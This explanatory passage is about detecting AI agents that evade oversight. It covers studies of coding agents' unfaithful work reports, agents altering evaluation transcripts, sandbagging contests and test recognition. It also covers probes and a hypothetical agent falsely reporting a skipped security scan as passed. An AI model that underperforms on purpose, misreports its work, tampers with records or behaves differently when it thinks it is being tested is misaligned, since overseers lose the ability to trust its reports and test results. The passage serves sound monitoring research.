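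The best substitute is a record that the agent didn't write. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with the commands and results recorded during the work. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. The paper's detector, which checks each claim against the records, caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The model the detector uses caught 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, and 79% of its alarms were correct.

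A checker can also inspect the machine once the agent has finished. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Two other checkers passed the run, but the stored media files showed the mistake.

These methods depend on records that the agent can't change. In July 2026, agents in a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), METR investigated and found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A log on a separate system that the agent can't reach would be better evidence.

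### What counts as ordinary work

In a face recognition test, the researchers know who is in front of the camera, but the right answer is often less clear for an agent's work. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. For 56 of these claims, the records still didn't show what state the work had been in.

Careful reviewers can also apply different standards. One agent reported that installing software had created a file. The researchers accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file, but their detector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

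Honest errors also make evasion harder to detect. Suppose that one report in 1,000 contains a deliberately false claim, while 37% contain an unfaithful claim of any kind. Even a perfect detector of unfaithful claims would flag about 370 reports for every one that contains a deliberate falsehood. As with makeup, many innocent cases would look the same to the monitor.

### Evasion by leaving something out

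Glasses and patches add something to a scene, but a model can evade oversight without adding anything, by withholding effort. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model conceals what it can do, for example in a test of dangerous abilities. A deliberate wrong answer may look just like a wrong answer from a model that couldn't answer correctly.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests than they could. The other three performed as well as they could, although two of these had unusual behaviors, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The second team had 160 person-hours to find the underperforming models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

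It judged only one of the five models correctly, and the only model it was confident about deploying was one of the two that were underperforming. With permission to train the models and another 80 person-hours, it judged two correctly.

The training worked better than that score suggests. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, both underperforming models showed their full ability. The second team had run out of time to try this on every model and test. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

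These models may have been unusually hard to catch. The first team had trained them directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing, and a monitor reading their chain of thought would have found no plan. In an easier practice round, reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly worked. But all the tests had clear right answers, and Taylor and colleagues expect underperformance could be harder to detect on open-ended tasks.

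The contest also gave a hint that extra aims may make language models perform worse. Teaching two of the honest models their odd habits lowered their scores on one test by about ten percentage points, so the first team had to leave that test out for those two models.

### Fewer chances to practise

Most attackers in the vision experiments had either the target's internal parameters or almost unlimited trials, but an agent at work normally has neither. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a model would find a one-off final check hard to exploit, because it may only partly know what the check involves and can't practise on it. These limits make evasion easier to detect than in most of the laboratory tests.

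But training can provide the practice if a monitor's verdict affects the score, as Google's accidental penalty did. Secrecy is also unreliable, according to the essay, because people have often fooled models without any practice and without being able to see inside them.

An agent may also resemble its monitor if the developer built both from the same family of models, so what convinces the agent may convince the monitor too. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes another demonstration, in which a model judged the safety of nearly all texts accurately but always approved its own dangerous answers on one subject. FAR.AI's researchers had trained it to do this, so the result shows only that such favouritism is possible.

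### Running the model again

An agent's developer can restore the same starting point, run the agent again and ask it questions, whereas a camera may see a passer-by only once. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that asking a model follow-up questions, and giving its new reasoning to the monitor, made it easier to monitor. Developers lose this advantage if the model is no longer available. Henry notes that METR couldn't query the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

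The developer can also change the setting and look for a change in behaviour. Security researchers have long done this with malware, software written to cause harm. They run a suspicious program in a sandbox, a closed-off computer where it can't do much damage. Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and behaves harmlessly if it finds them. *Efficient detection of split personalities in malware* (2010) describes how to catch such malware by running the program both in the sandbox and on an ordinary machine and comparing what it does.

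Here the trace is the difference in the program's behaviour between the two settings, so the analyst doesn't need to know how the program recognised the sandbox. The analyst also doesn't need a general definition of ordinary behaviour, because the program's conduct in one setting is the baseline for its conduct in the other. For AI agents, comparing the two settings partly solves the problem of the missing original.

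But programs also vary for innocent reasons, so one difference proves little. Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti, in *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware*, ran each program three times in each of four sandboxes. They listed the lasting changes and network activity in every run, and measured the distance between two lists a and b as

J(a, b) = 1 − |a ∩ b| / |a ∪ b|

This is the share of all the listed actions that appear in only one of the runs. If one run contains eight actions and another contains the same eight plus two more, the distance is 0.2. The evasion score is then

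E = max [ distance(i, j) − max(diameter(i), diameter(j)) ]

where the first maximum is over all pairs of sandboxes i and j. The distance between two sandboxes is the largest distance between a run in one and a run in the other. The diameter of a sandbox is the largest distance between two runs inside it. A program therefore gets a high score only if it varies more between sandboxes than within them.

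This correction made a large difference. Of 1,686 malware samples from late 2010 and early 2011, 59% behaved differently in at least one sandbox if any single lasting change counted as a difference, but only 26% had an evasion score above the researchers' threshold. Even a high score doesn't prove evasion. In a smaller set that the researchers checked by hand, 43 samples behaved differently in at least one sandbox, but only 23 were evading the monitoring. Of the other 20, some needed missing software, for example, and others failed on a German version of Windows.

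In *BareCloud*, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel (2014) reduced such errors by installing the same software on every machine and running each program on all of them at once. They chose a strict threshold that caught 40% of 111 evasive samples and raised no false alarms on 119 non-evasive ones. They then flagged 5,835 of 110,005 recent samples. A false-alarm rate of 1% could easily have gone unnoticed among 119 samples, but it would mean that about 1,000 of the 5,835 were flagged by mistake.

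A developer could use the same method on an agent. Suppose the agent skips a required check in 10% of runs that look like real work and 2% of runs that look like tests. In 20 runs of each kind, it would skip about two checks in the runs that look like real work and perhaps none in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 200 runs of each kind, it would skip about 20 and 4, a difference more than three times the usual random variation.

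### When the model recognises the test

Comparing behaviour across settings fails if the evader recognises every setting as a test, because it then behaves well in all of them. Kirat and colleagues tried to prevent this by including a physical computer with no monitoring software inside it among their settings. They watched its network traffic from outside and compared its disk before and after each run.

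Agents have more ways than malware to recognise a test. According to *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026), malware tries to work out whether an analyst controls the machine, while an agent could also find clues in the wording of its instructions, the files it finds or the way its tools respond. The agent may only need to work out whether its actions have real consequences.

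Real use would be the closest equivalent of an ordinary computer, but a developer can't let an agent do real damage to see whether it would. Aonzo and colleagues suggest running agents on realistic systems that hold back irreversible actions, varying the test conditions and reporting the worst result. They also suggest repeating the tests at unpredictable times after release and treating repeated attempts to examine the test environment as a warning sign. An agent that searches for signs of a test may leave a trace even if it then behaves perfectly.

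Developers can also plant an opportunity to misbehave that no honest agent would take. An agent that takes it reveals its dishonesty, but a refusal is weaker evidence of honesty, since an agent that recognises the test will also refuse.

Several refusals are stronger evidence if the tests differ from each other. Suppose a model willing to misbehave has an even chance of recognising each test. If these chances are independent, ten refusals divide the odds that it is such a model by about 1,000. But if all ten tests share the same giveaway, the model will recognise either all of them or none, so ten refusals only halve the odds, as one would. *Loss of Oversight*, which reports interviews with experts, lists the value of evidence from such planted tests as an unresolved disagreement.

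### Looking inside the model

Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers in one of the model's layers. In its simplest form, it computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of numbers from that layer, and w and b are values learned from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. A high score triggers an alarm. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, further automated investigation and a human response.

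Probes may find information that a model doesn't express. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that if a model has a secret goal and always denies it, its output may contain no evidence of the goal. To illustrate, FAR.AI's researchers trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having a hidden goal, which it did even under persistent questioning. But this example only weakly supports the argument, because anyone who counted words across many physics answers would find the pattern without looking inside the model.

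In the contest over underperforming models, probes for deception correctly identified one of the two. They also raised false alarms over the honest models' odd habits, and the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. The rules banned the other team from training its models to defeat such detectors, because earlier research had shown this was possible. Reading a model's inner layers therefore offers the most protection when developers don't train on the results.

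### What one copy shows about the others

Catching one person in adversarial glasses shows nothing about the next person in the queue, but one confirmed case of evasion by an AI model is evidence about every copy of that model. The copies share the same weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour. The developer can also restore the conditions that led to the evasion, run the model 1,000 times and measure how often it happens again.

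A monitor that misses most evasion attempts is still likely to catch one if there are many. Suppose copies of a model carry out a million tasks and attempt evasion in one of every 10,000, for a total of 100 attempts. A monitor with an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. If someone distinguishes that alarm from the false ones, the developer learns about every copy, because they are all the same model.

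But the attempts may not be independent. Copies that share a tendency to misbehave may also share a method that the monitor always misses, and then all 100 attempts will succeed. Shared weights make evasion easier to study after the first confirmed case, but they don't guarantee that any case will be confirmed.

### Misleading without meaning to

Unlike a person wearing adversarial glasses, an agent can leave a misleading record without intending to deceive. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what their written reasoning contains. Better text prediction and some design changes improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and training on text written by other models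 could increase their control over its contents. Earlier OpenAI tests had found that this control fell with further training, so the effect may depend on the kind of training. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

A false report may also be an honest mistake. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to repair a database while an outside program restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Each time, the agent had first run a test that happened to succeed just before the fault returned. When nothing restored the fault, all 17 runs ended with a working repair and a correct report.

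A careless agent has no plan to deceive, so a monitor that looks for one in its reasoning will find nothing. But the agent also doesn't hide the evidence, and in this test a check of the database exposed all 11 false reports.

Intent matters more when people decide what to do about an alarm. Malware is designed to do harm, while agents usually do useful work. But Aonzo and colleagues point out that the same action can serve either purpose. An upload to a cloud folder, for example, could be theft or a backup. *DecepEval* (2026), a test for deception in agents, includes a task in which the judge must not treat a tool failure alone as deception.

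It can also help to compare how often the agent makes false reports with and without being told that someone will check them. If the rate is the same, carelessness is the more likely explanation. If false reports are rarer when the agent has been told, its behaviour depends on being monitored, although the reminder might also just make it more careful.

### A skipped check, four ways

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to update its payment software and run a security scan before finishing. The agent makes the update, skips the scan and writes "Security scan passed".

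To an onlooker, a false sentence in an agent's report looks exactly like one in an honest report. Among the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues sorted by type, 13 misreported which actions the agent had taken and 21 misreported the result of a check. Their collection may understate how common these are, because it contains only claims that a user had already challenged.

A detector that compares the report with the log should find a claim about a scan but no command that ran one. Based on the figures for Yang's detector, it would have a good chance of catching this. But Yang's detector also flagged about 2% of faithful claims. An average report in the test contained about six claims, so if errors are independent, the detector would flag roughly one in eight completely honest reports.

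Finding a command in the log doesn't prove the agent's claim about the result either. In one real case, an agent reported "All clean" after running a program that checks code for errors. The output the agent had kept showed only that the program had checked 236 files, and a later check found a formatting error. None of these agents was known to be trying to get past the detector, so an agent that adapts to evade it might be harder to catch.

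Across many cases, the company can compare the number of scans that agents reported with the number that the scanning service recorded. If agents reported 10,000 scans and the service recorded 9,950, 50 are missing. The main weakness of looking for unusual rates is that the company has to know how often honest agents skip scans. This comparison doesn't require that, because the two totals should be equal. But a fault in the service's log could also explain the gap, and the totals alone don't show which reports are false.

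An investigator can match individual reports to scans, run the scan on a saved copy of the software, and restart the agent from the same point to see how often it skips the scan again. This could show that the report was false, and perhaps that the agent's behaviour depends on whether it expects a check. But it takes time. In the cases Yang and colleagues followed, dealing with a challenged claim took an average of four more user messages and almost 13 minutes of recorded work by the agent.

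If the agent had skipped the scan and said nothing about it, a detector that checks claims would have found no false claim. To catch the omission, the company would need a list of required checks to compare with the scanning service's records.
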